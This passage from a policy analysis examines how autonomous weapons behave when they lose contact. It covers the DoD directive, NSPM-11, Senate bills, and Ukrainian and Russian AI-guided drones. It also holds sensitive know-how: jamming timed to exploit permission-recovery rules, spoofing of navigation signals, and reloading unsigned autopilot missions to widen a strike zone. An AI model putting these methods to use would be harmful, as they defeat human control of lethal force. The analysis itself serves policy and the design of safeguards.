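| Does it name lost communications as a design condition? | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No, only as a possible cause of failure |
| What if a semi-autonomous weapon also has an autonomous mode? | Not stated directly | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
| Is a type of target a "specific target group"? | Not defined | No |
| Which limits apply to an engagement? | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
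| What must a weapon do when it cannot meet them? | Stop, or seek operator input | Stop, or obtain operator input |

Both versions tie the duty to stop to the limits, so a weapon that loses contact may continue while it is still inside them. Neither version gives figures for the limits, so a commander who intends a drone to hunt across a province for 30 days has set a time and an area. In the formula *L* ≥ *R* + *B* for a credential's lifetime, the directive requires some limit on the blackout *B* but leaves its size to the commander. A treaty sets a 30-day limit for scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct, but the directive does not apply to mines.

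The patrol drone that loses contact at 08:00 is approved to attack radar vehicles in the valley until 13:00. Because "radar vehicles" is a type of target, the directive's 2023 text makes this drone an autonomous weapon, which would need senior review before it entered service. Once in service, it may continue until 13:00, when it must stop because it cannot obtain further input. The directive does not protect the troops in the captured radar vehicle between 10:00 and 13:00.

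### A selected target that moves

Scharre considers the most significant clarification in the 2023 text to be its new definition of "specific target group", a term that had caused considerable confusion. It now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would be responsible for an unlawful attack if they did.

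After 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is about 1,257 square kilometres. The weapon could mistake any tank of the same model in that area for a member of the formation, so the operator's selection has become an approval for a type of target in an area. The directive treats a weapon that acts on such an approval as autonomous.

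With a working link, the operator could look again and select the tanks one by one. Without one, the selection has to expire. If the nearest other tanks of that model are 5 kilometres away, and both groups can move at 30 kilometres an hour, they could mix after five minutes. After that, matching the tank model doesn't show that the drone has found the tanks the operator chose. A selected bridge needs no such time limit because it doesn't move.

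### Supervision that depends on a radio

The 2023 text also changed an exemption from senior review, and that change may matter more in a blackout than the missing clause. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks. Scharre explains that the people were beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

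The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons that defend an installation from another location, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The supervisor may be connected to these weapons only by a data link. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon can still select and engage targets, and nobody can stop it. The directive does not prescribe what the weapon should do then.

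The exemption is limited to weapons that attack equipment, and a strict reviewer could narrow it further. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon whose link fails under the jamming its designers expected arguably does not meet that requirement. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new review if its developers expect substantially different enemy countermeasures. Both safeguards work only if someone treats a vulnerable link as a reason for review.

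### The order for a new text

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described officials hurrying to meet the deadline.

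No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, but the directive could still have changed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary must tell the defence committees about any modification within 30 days and explain the reasons, which the secretary could do without publishing the text. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which sets two requirements that are hard to reconcile when a weapon loses contact. First, AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Nobody can do either remotely while the link is down. Second, the government must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use. Read literally,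 the second requirement counts against any weapon that fails closed when jammed, because an adversary with a jammer can prevent its use.

That literal reading is probably broader than the drafters intended. The sentence mentions contract clauses, and it followed a dispute, described by the Arms Control Association, over the AI company Anthropic's refusal to drop contract limits on autonomous weapons. Even so, an official who wants weapons to continue without contact can cite it, while one who wants them to stop can cite controllability. This conflict resembles the nuclear planners' always/never problem, and offline authorization is one of the few ways to meet part of both demands.

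CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different revision, which would extend the directive to the command software that assigns targets to drones. This would affect how a drone out of contact is classified. Suppose that software at headquarters picks a truck and sends its position to a drone, which then loses its link and attacks. The drone didn't select the target, so it looks semi-autonomous. But no person selected the truck either, and the 2023 text defines an operator as a person. A signature on the order would prove only that it came from headquarters. CSIS wants to widen the definition as part of a faster move to autonomous warfare, but the argument is equally useful to people who want tighter control.

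### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons. It would require that human operators can supervise the weapons and intervene in or end an engagement, that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control, and that controllers receive adequate monitoring data. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

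Supervision, intervention, manual control and monitoring all need a communications link when the operator is far away. If the bill required them at every moment, it would rule out using remote autonomous weapons under jamming, and that use is a large part of the case for building them. The committee supports such weapons, so that reading is unlikely. If the bill requires only that a weapon has these features while it is in contact, a developer could comply without deciding what the weapon does when it loses contact. A sentence stating which functions must stop when supervision is lost, and after how long, would resolve the ambiguity.

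The record of targeting decisions is the exception, because the weapon can keep it on its own. Investigators can read the record only after the weapon returns or reconnects, as with the stored measurements in ERASMUS. A one-way attack drone would have to transmit its record before impact.

The draft drew on several Democratic bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's contribution as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the Senate's proposals still leave important gaps in civilian protection. Congress had not settled the question by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong limits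 in the final bill.

Congress already requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver of the senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can grant a waiver in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request it. Urgent need is most likely in a war with heavy jamming, so the weapons with the least contact may also be the ones that do not get the senior review.

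### The Red Cross and Geneva

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that select people as targets. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also called for human supervision that allows people to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

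A weapon can enforce limits on target, duration and area using only its onboard equipment and data, as it does with any pre-loaded approval. These limits reduce harm by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose that 40 civilian vehicles an hour cross the valley and the drone's software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a radar vehicle. Over six hours, it would make 0.24 such mistakes on average. Limiting the approval to three hours would halve that figure, as would limiting it to an area with half the traffic. If the approval also allows only one attack, the drone can act on at most one such mistake.

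The requirement for human supervision is harder to meet. A state that treated supervision as a condition of every attack could not use autonomous weapons in a blackout, while a state that treated it as one safeguard among several might accept tighter limits on time and area when supervision is absent. The ICRC recommends a combination of limits but gives no figures for how much tighter those limits should be without supervision, so negotiators would have to work that out.

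Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. Just Security reports that governments were still discussing draft text in 2025, and that disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons has held back common rules. About 30 countries have called for a ban, which the US government does not support.

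The talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a strict rule. But the convention's protocol on mines shows that governments can agree on technical limits for weapons that no one controls after launch. A rule for drones could likewise set a maximum period without contact and a maximum share of weapons that may exceed it.

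### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

To turn such a rule into something a machine can carry out, Burak Oktenli (2026) proposes that a weapon's permissions should shrink as soon as its links or sensors degrade, and return only after lasting evidence that those links or sensors have recovered. Permissions return more slowly because a drone that regains them too soon may attack something its approver no longer wants it to attack, while one that gives them up during a harmless two-second fade loses only a little time.

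A drone might, for example, have three permission states. While in contact, it may attack any target its operator selects. When the link drops, it may attack only individual targets the operator selected beforehand, which is roughly what the Pentagon's 2012 clause required. When the time limit passes or the drone can no longer trust its position, it locks its weapon and may only navigate, observe and return.

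A permission can also shrink gradually. Suppose a drone may attack only inside a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, and it loses satellite navigation, so its position error grows by up to 1 kilometre an hour. To be sure its attacks stay inside the circle, it has to keep them away from the edge by the size of the error. After three hours it can attack only within 2 kilometres of the centre, which is 16 per cent of the original area. After five hours it cannot attack at all. The drone can apply this rule without receiving a message, and an enemy who blocks its navigation cannot make it attack outside the circle.

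Recovery is harder, because the returning satellite signal may be a spoof. The drone can compare the signal with its own position estimate. If the estimate puts it within 3 kilometres of some point and the signal puts it 8 kilometres from that point, the drone should reject the signal. But a false position 2 kilometres from the point would pass this test however long the drone waited, since a spoofer can keep a false signal steady. Even a signal that stays consistent over time therefore needs confirmation from an independent source, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks.

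### Pulsed jamming

Links have a similar problem when a jammer switches on and off. Suppose an enemy repeatedly jams for 50 seconds and pauses for 10. A drone that regains full permission with the first good message will regain it in every pause. If it takes 15 seconds without a message to notice that the link has gone, it has full permission for about 25 seconds in every minute, but its approver can see what it is doing and stop it for at most 10 of them.

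An enemy would rarely want a hostile drone to have more permission, except perhaps one it has lured towards friendly troops or civilians. The same pattern can also arise by accident, when a jammer sweeps across several frequencies or the drone flies behind a row of hills.

One remedy is to require an unbroken run of messages. If the base sends one message a second and each arrives with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average wait for *k* in a row is:

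*W* = (*q*<sup>−*k*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *q*) seconds

| Share of messages that arrive | Average wait for 10 in a row | Average wait for 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 90% | 19 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 80% | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 50% | 34 minutes | 24 days |

Requiring a drone to receive 20 messages in a row before it regains permission separates good links from bad ones very well. A healthy link meets this requirement in under half a minute, while one that loses half its messages almost never does. However, jamming causes losses in bursts, so the formula behind these estimates does not describe a deliberate opponent. An enemy who knows the requirement can pause jamming for 21 seconds, long enough for the drone to regain permission.

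The drone also cannot tell from counting messages whether the approver withdrew its permission during the jamming. It should therefore complete a live key check, in which the approver signs the current permission, before it regains any permissions. A pause long enough for this exchange also gives the approver time to refuse. The run of good messages is then useful mainly to stop the drone from switching back and forth.

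Slow recovery makes the drone easier to disrupt. If it reduces its permission when it misses one message and needs 20 in a row to recover, an enemy can hold it in the reduced state by jamming for one second in every 20. The jammer transmits only 5 per cent of the time, so it uses less power and is harder to find. Designers can let the drone miss a few messages before reducing its permission, but it will then keep full permission a little longer after a real loss of contact.

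### A safe zone for the enemy

The main military objection is that if weapons lose permission under jamming, every jammer creates a zone in which the enemy is safe from those weapons. An army could put a jammer beside each headquarters and air defence battery, and the side that followed the rule would lose the use of its drones where it needed them most. An opponent without such a rule would not have this weakness.

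The objection is strongest against a weapon that locks completely. Oktenli's principle requires permissions to shrink but leaves open how far. If a drone may still attack individual targets that an operator selected before launch, it can attack a headquarters whose position the operator already knew, even when jammed. The jammer then protects only targets the drone finds after losing contact, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a barn. A fresh human judgement matters most for these targets because nobody has looked at them yet.

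A commander can reduce the protected group further by approving more before launch, for example any launcher in a small area for one hour. The drone then counts as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive and needs the senior review, but it does not need contact. Commanders could also use artillery or crewed aircraft inside the jammed zone, and a jammer reveals its position when it transmits.

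Jamming still protects mobile targets that the approval does not cover. A state that wants a human decision on each new target must either accept that jamming will sometimes save the target or find a link that the enemy cannot jam. A side that attacks those targets without one gains an advantage, which is why drones that finish an attack after losing contact are already in service. How much a state gives up by holding back depends on how many worthwhile targets appear only after the link is lost. There may be almost none in a strike on an airfield, but a search for mobile launchers may find nearly all of its targets after that point.

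### Cached identities and stored mission policies

The Tactical Edge Triad Architecture is a proposal for applying permissions close to the fighting, where links to a central server are unreliable. Devices store mission policies and cached identities, so they can determine what to allow without contacting headquarters.

A cached identity is a local copy of the information a device needs to recognize someone. In an ordinary network, a server looks up the person making a request and confirms that their certificate is still valid. With a cached copy, a drone could check the certificate itself against an authority's public key stored on board. If jamming cut the drone off from headquarters but not from a company commander two kilometres away, the commander could still sign a live approval, which would be as current as one from the capital.

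Revocation is again the weakness, because a disloyal officer whom headquarters dismisses during the blackout can go on signing approvals until their certificate expires. Headquarters can limit the damage by giving nearby commanders narrower powers than its own. For example, it might let them stop an attack or choose among listed targets but reserve the power to add a new type of target.

A stored mission policy is a signed file that sets out what the drone may do in each condition: which targets, in which area, until when, and on whose approval. It serves as a pre-loaded approval, with branches for lost links and failing sensors. The 2023 directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Changing the program would force the owner to reseal any key tied to the software, but commanders can change a separate policy file without touching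 the program. Most attestation protocols do not measure data memory, so the drone has to check the file's signature each time it uses the file. It also has to reject older versions, or a holder could reload an earlier, broader policy whose signature is still valid.

The directive calls for tests under realistic conditions that include enemy action. Simply switching off the radio would be too easy a test for this architecture. Testers would need to jam the drone with pauses timed to match the recovery rule, feed it a false navigation signal that drifts slowly, and have a commander's authority end halfway through the blackout. They would then have to count how often the drone acted on an expired permission and how often it refused to act on a valid one.

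## Drones that finish an attack after losing contact

Signed policy files with a branch for every failure are still a proposal. The drones that now fly through jamming rely on simpler approvals, either loaded before launch or given by a person in flight just before the link drops. An operator may lock the drone on to one object in its camera view, or planners may give it a point on a map. The broadest approvals specify only a type of object, an area and a period, and the drone's software searches for a match. Under Directive 3000.09, only drones with this broadest kind of approval are autonomous weapons.

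### One object, locked on by the operator

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and without a pilot it usually misses. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through this gap. CSIS describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common systems:

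1. Before each mission, the crew enters a PIN. Without it, the targeting function stays off.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by live video. If jamming interrupts the signal on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.
3. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock.
4. The drone tracks the selected point in its camera image and steers itself into it. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections.

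The pilot approves one target moments before the strike. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously, which takes 4 to 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. CSIS says that in Ukrainian practice operators can override autonomous functions, so a pilot who sees a child run towards the target may be able to turn the drone away, but only until it enters the jammed zone. The blackout is so short that the facts behind the approval have little time to change.

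The PIN is an offline authorization check in everyday use. An enemy who captures the drone without the code cannot use its targeting. But like a permissive action link, the code does not restrict what the crew can target. Once they have entered it, they can lock on to an ambulance as easily as a tank.

The software may also influence which object the drone locks onto. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, whose guidance system is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If Mex sets a point "2-3 kilometres away from the car" during the approach, the system adjusts to the car. He probably means that the drone is still that far from the car when he sets the point. On either reading, the pilot gives a rough indication and the software finds the object. If two cars are side by side, the drone might pick the one the pilot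 did not mean.

### Hit rates and numbers

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit needs 6.7 drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. The head of The Fourth Law, which makes a rival module, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent.

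The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, not from trials in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone. CSIS says highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software, so their gain would be smaller. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. He expected more use of fibre-optic drones, which jamming does not affect. Hit rates also don't show how often drones that missed their targets struck something else.

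Adoption has grown quickly. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, definitely had AI guidance. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that the software spread to short-range quadcopters in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. One of these fixed-wing drones is the Hornet, which is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (about 110 a day) and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

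### A point on a map

For decades, cruise missiles have attacked mapped points that planners chose before launch, so the weapon only has to determine its own position. A drone can do this without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite pictures, as Ukraine's defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

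If such a drone carries no radio link, nobody can call it off after launch, so the approval has to hold for the whole flight. A 500-kilometre flight at 150 kilometres an hour takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with seconds for a target lock. The method suits fixed targets such as bridges and fuel depots. Rozouvan repeats a claim that a Russian security source made to the state agency Tass: most Ukrainian drones flying into Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while some, aimed at the most valuable targets, remain under active control.

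On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled close to them in trucks. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and automatically struck their assigned targets. Ukraine's security service had thus approved specific targets at each base before the drones launched. A pilot could still call off an attack while the signal lasted. After that, a drone would continue its attack even if the bomber it was targeting had left and a fuel truck and its driver were there instead.

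Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters the number was closer to 20. Neither count separates strikes that pilots completed from those that drones finished alone, so the attack is poor evidence of how well the fallback worked.

A drone that recognises its target from a stored picture is not restricted to exact coordinates. In an introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), the editor Nick Turse describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night. The plan had not been carried out by late August. Each drone would compare its camera view with uploaded aerial maps and dive at whatever resembled its target's image. Planners would have approved a particular place, but a drone could mistake a similar building for it. They also could not know which passengers or ground staff would be there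 when the drones arrived.

### Any object of a given type

The Israeli Harpy has operated under this kind of approval since the 1990s. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), an article about a newer drone, notes that the Harpy can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. A military radar transmits a signal that few civilian objects resemble. Identifying a target by camera is harder, because a military truck and a civilian one may be the same model.

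The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a camera, became the best-known case in 2021. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020 the Tripoli government's forces had used drones against retreating troops and supply convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among "lethal autonomous weapons systems" programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

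The evidence shows that the Kargu-2, a drone described as able to find and attack people on its own, was in Libya, but leaves open whether anyone used it that way. Many news reports concluded that one had done so, but the panel's text describes no individual Kargu-2 attack, gives no casualties from one, and does not establish that anyone had switched on an autonomous mode. It also says the drones "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests that pilots flew at least some of them. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, though STM had an obvious interest in saying so. The panel did not name anyone who had approved a target, a type of target or an area. STM advertises a way to abort an attack in flight, but that would need a link to the operator.

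Accounts also conflict on whether the operator or the software picks the Ukrainian Hornet's targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in 24 Канал that the operator picks and marks the target, and the drone then stays locked on it through the dive, when its satellite link may drop. In the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press, an operator flies a mid-range drone to a designated square on the map, where the software recognises military equipment, marks it and dives. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, the AI's precise role is very difficult to establish.

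These accounts may describe different drones or different modes of one drone. Who chooses the target matters because Ukraine has said that a human must make every decision to strike. An operator who marks a truck has chosen the target, while one who hands over control at the edge of the square has decided to attack there but left the software to choose the target. In either case, the operator could call off the attack while the satellite link held.

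### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone hit a wall as it flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe the Russian military programmed the drone with an approximate target and left its software to pick the exact object, such as a propane tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says both sides had previously used AI in drones only to hit targets an operator had chosen.

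The physical evidence is better than in Libya. Investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others, and the newspaper photographed the drone and its computer module. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) identifies the module as an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Its data was unencrypted, so the investigators could look at pictures from the flight and see which objects the code was trained to recognise.

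The drone crashed before it reached the petrol station, so the headline that it "chose its own target" is harder to support for the strike itself. Its software may have recognised a tank and steered badly, or never recognised anything. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city had also accepted much of the danger before the software selected any target. The investigators say the attack was approved before launch and needed no pilot at the end. They do not establish whether anyone could still have called the drone back.

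CSIS says that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. Encryption also makes it harder for a captor to edit what a drone looks for and send the drone back. If the software is readable, as it was on the unencrypted module, and nothing checks who has changed it, a captor can change what the drone is authorized to attack.

### The Swedish test

Scaleout, a Swedish software company, has published more detail than any combatant. In January 2026, at a test range in Karlskoga, a drone running its software detected several objects in the snow. According to InternetUA, it ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. In September, Amir (2026) brought the test to wider attention in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, and noted that the drone had relied on a map drawn by humans.

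People approved the mission before take-off by setting its limits and pressing the start button, but they did not choose the target vehicle. Reports disagree about what they could do after take-off. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) credits the drone with "zero external comms", while InternetUA says a pilot stood by with a constant link and never had to intervene. Both can be right if the link existed for safety and the software did not use it. In that case, the pilot could have called off the attack at any time. The test would still show that a drone can select a target without a person, but not how it behaves when it actually loses contact.

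Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the stages from search to strike:

1. A small vision model examines the camera image and labels each object it recognises, with a confidence score. The labels take about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone at 20 metres a second travels 60 centimetres.
2. The software estimates each object's distance from its apparent size, using the known dimensions of that type. Averaging many frames brought the estimated position to within 1 or 2 metres of the true one.
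3. A weighted formula ranks the objects, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score.
4. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. When the software recognises the target again with enough confidence, it steers the drone towards it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

Scaleout's account differs from the press accounts in some details. It names the airframe as an Airolit S1, while InternetUA names BAE Systems' ALMA. It lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as target types, but no engineering vehicle. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of these, or the accounts may combine different flights. Scaleout also lists satellite-position drift as a source of error, so the drone apparently used satellite navigation, which a wartime jammer would also attack.

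The ranking stage deserves as much scrutiny as the recognition stage. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the software scores each target by multiplying its value by the software's confidence in the identification. A radar vehicle worth 5 points, recognised with 95 per cent confidence, scores 4.75. A civilian lorry that the software mistakes for a launcher worth 10 points, with only 50 per cent confidence, scores 5, so the drone attacks the lorry. The approver can prevent this by excluding targets below a minimum confidence from the ranking, but must set that minimum before launch.

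In the fourth and fifth stages, the drone can also switch to a lookalike target, for example when one launcher drives behind a barn and another comes out. An approval for any launcher in the area permits the switch, but one for only the first launcher does not.

### How errors grow with the approval

The cost of a broad approval depends on how many wrong objects the drone will encounter. Suppose it covers 20 square kilometres with 0.5 civilian trucks per square kilometre, and that the software has a 5 per cent chance of taking any one of them for a military target:

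20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 expected errors

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among the ten trucks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 per cent. A one-way drone can act on only one error, but a group of drones, or a single drone that carries several bombs, can act on more.

Time adds to the number of trucks. If each stays in the area for 15 minutes on average, 40 new ones arrive every hour.

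| Area and duration | Civilian trucks encountered | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km², single pass | 0.5 on average | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 20 km², single pass | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 km², one hour | 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 20 km², three hours | 130 | 6.5 | 99.9% |

The size of the "designated square" matters when a Ukrainian operator hands over to the software, as the example of a single square kilometre shows. Treating the software's errors as independent is a simplification, because software that mistakes one van for a launcher will probably make the same mistake with every van of that model.

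These figures also leave out the real target. Suppose one launcher is in the 20 square kilometres with the ten trucks, and the software recognises it 90 per cent of the time. The drone meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it classifies as a launcher. It then hits the launcher about 71 per cent of the time and a civilian truck about 23 per cent of the time, and otherwise finds nothing. If the launcher left before the drone arrived, the chance of hitting a truck rises to 40 per cent, and any attack would be a mistake. The approval file and the software are the same in both cases, but in the second the information behind the approval is out of date, and nobody can update the drone during a blackout.

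At Ukraine's rate of use, even a low error rate would produce frequent wrong strikes. If software made the final choice on half of the 110 Hornet flights a day and chose wrongly once in 100 times, there would be a wrong strike about every two days. That error rate is illustrative, and no public figure exists.

### When "tank" changes its meaning

Armies try to fool the software that drones use to recognise targets. Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on their vehicles, and both Russia and Ukraine use decoys. Ukraine's defence ministry says its systems detect decoys by their shape, surface texture and heat. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* discusses a scenario in which an army piles tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognise them. The remedy is to retrain the model, sometimes within hours.

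Retraining the recognition model can widen what an approval allows in practice, even if nobody edits the approval. A model retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres may also mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for a tank. If the share of trucks it mistakes for tanks rose from 5 to 8 per cent, the expected number of these errors on a single pass over the 20 square kilometres would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while the wording of the approval would still be "tanks, in this area, until 13:00".

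US Army rules require a new legal review when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The Lieber Institute article asks when retraining counts as such a change, and suggests letting lawyers closer to the front conduct the reviews. An approval file could also include the hash of the model it covers, so that a drone carrying any other version rejects the file. Every update would then need a new approval, which would burden a unit that updates daily but would make someone decide whether the old permission still fits.

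### Boundaries that move, and files that come back

An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. A circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of about 2.5 kilometres. If the estimate is off by 500 metres, about 2.5 square kilometres of the circle the drone searches lie outside the approved area. This hardly matters on empty farmland. But if the part outside is the edge of a town with ten trucks per square kilometre, it contains 25 trucks and adds about 1.3 expected errors, more than twice the number expected in the whole area the officer approved.

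Misidentifying an object can also make the software misjudge its location. Scaleout's method computes distance as *f* × *W*/*w*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *W* the object's real width and *w* its width in the image. If the software mistakes a van 400 metres away for a launcher twice as wide, it will calculate a distance of 800 metres, which could place the van inside the approved area when it is actually outside. A single misidentification can therefore defeat both the target-type check and the area check.

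The approval can also remain usable after its mission ends. A one-way drone destroys its copy of the approval, but the same file may still be on the crew's laptop, ready to load onto another drone. A drone that drops a bomb and returns still carries its copy. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian kit whose makers use the open-source autopilot ArduPilot to upload missions that find and destroy targets within a zone. An ordinary ArduPilot mission is an unsigned list of waypoints and commands, so unless the manufacturer adds a check, anyone who can load a mission can make the autopilot fly an old one or one with a larger zone.

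A signature on the file prevents anyone from widening the authorized area undetected. To prevent reuse, the signed file also has to name the drone and the mission, and the drone has to keep a record of the missions it has flown that survives a restart. None of these measures stops a hurried officer from authorizing a 20-square-kilometre circle when two square kilometres would be enough.

### The comparison with artillery

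The military case for bounded approvals starts with a comparison to artillery. An officer who orders a battery to shell a crossroads approves a place and a time, using information that may be several minutes old. The shells take up to a minute to arrive, and nobody can call them back. They hit whatever is there, including a bus that has just arrived. Armies and their lawyers have long accepted such orders, provided that the officer first checks the target carefully and weighs the likely harm to civilians. A drone that attacks only launchers inside a drawn area seems more restrained, because it will usually not attack the bus.

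The reply is that an artillery officer chooses the crossroads as the aim point, while the drone itself selects which truck to hit. A shell that goes astray generally lands near its aim point, so the officer knows which ground to check. The area within 200 metres of the crossroads is 0.13 square kilometres, small enough for an observer to watch. A drone can strike the wrong vehicle anywhere in its approved 20 square kilometres, an area about 160 times as large, and will hit whichever one looks most like a target. After a wrong strike, investigators can ask the artillery officer why they chose that crossroads. The person who approved the drone's use can explain the choice of area, period and target type, but finding out why it hit that particular truck would require examining a vision model and a few frames of video, which a one-way drone usually destroys.

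Some artillery shells also select their own targets, which weakens the reply. BONUS, a shell from BAE Systems Bofors and a French partner, releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at vehicles they detect. Each submunition searches up to 32,000 square metres for a matter of seconds. The drone's search area of 20 square kilometres is 625 times as large, and its search may last for hours. If an officer has just watched a small area and lets a drone search it for a few minutes, the order is close to a BONUS fire order. But an officer who sends the drone to search a district until the afternoon is approving attacks on vehicles that may not have arrived yet.

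## Permits checked by the device itself: drone no-fly zones and AI chip licences

An ordinary ArduPilot mission carries no signature, so the autopilot cannot verify whether the file came from an officer or a thief. Two civilian designs do make a device check a permit when no one but its user is present. The drone maker DJI built aircraft that would not enter certain areas without an unlocking licence, and researchers have proposed AI chips that stop or slow down when their licence runs out. In both designs the check has to restrain the person who holds the device, as it would on a captured drone.

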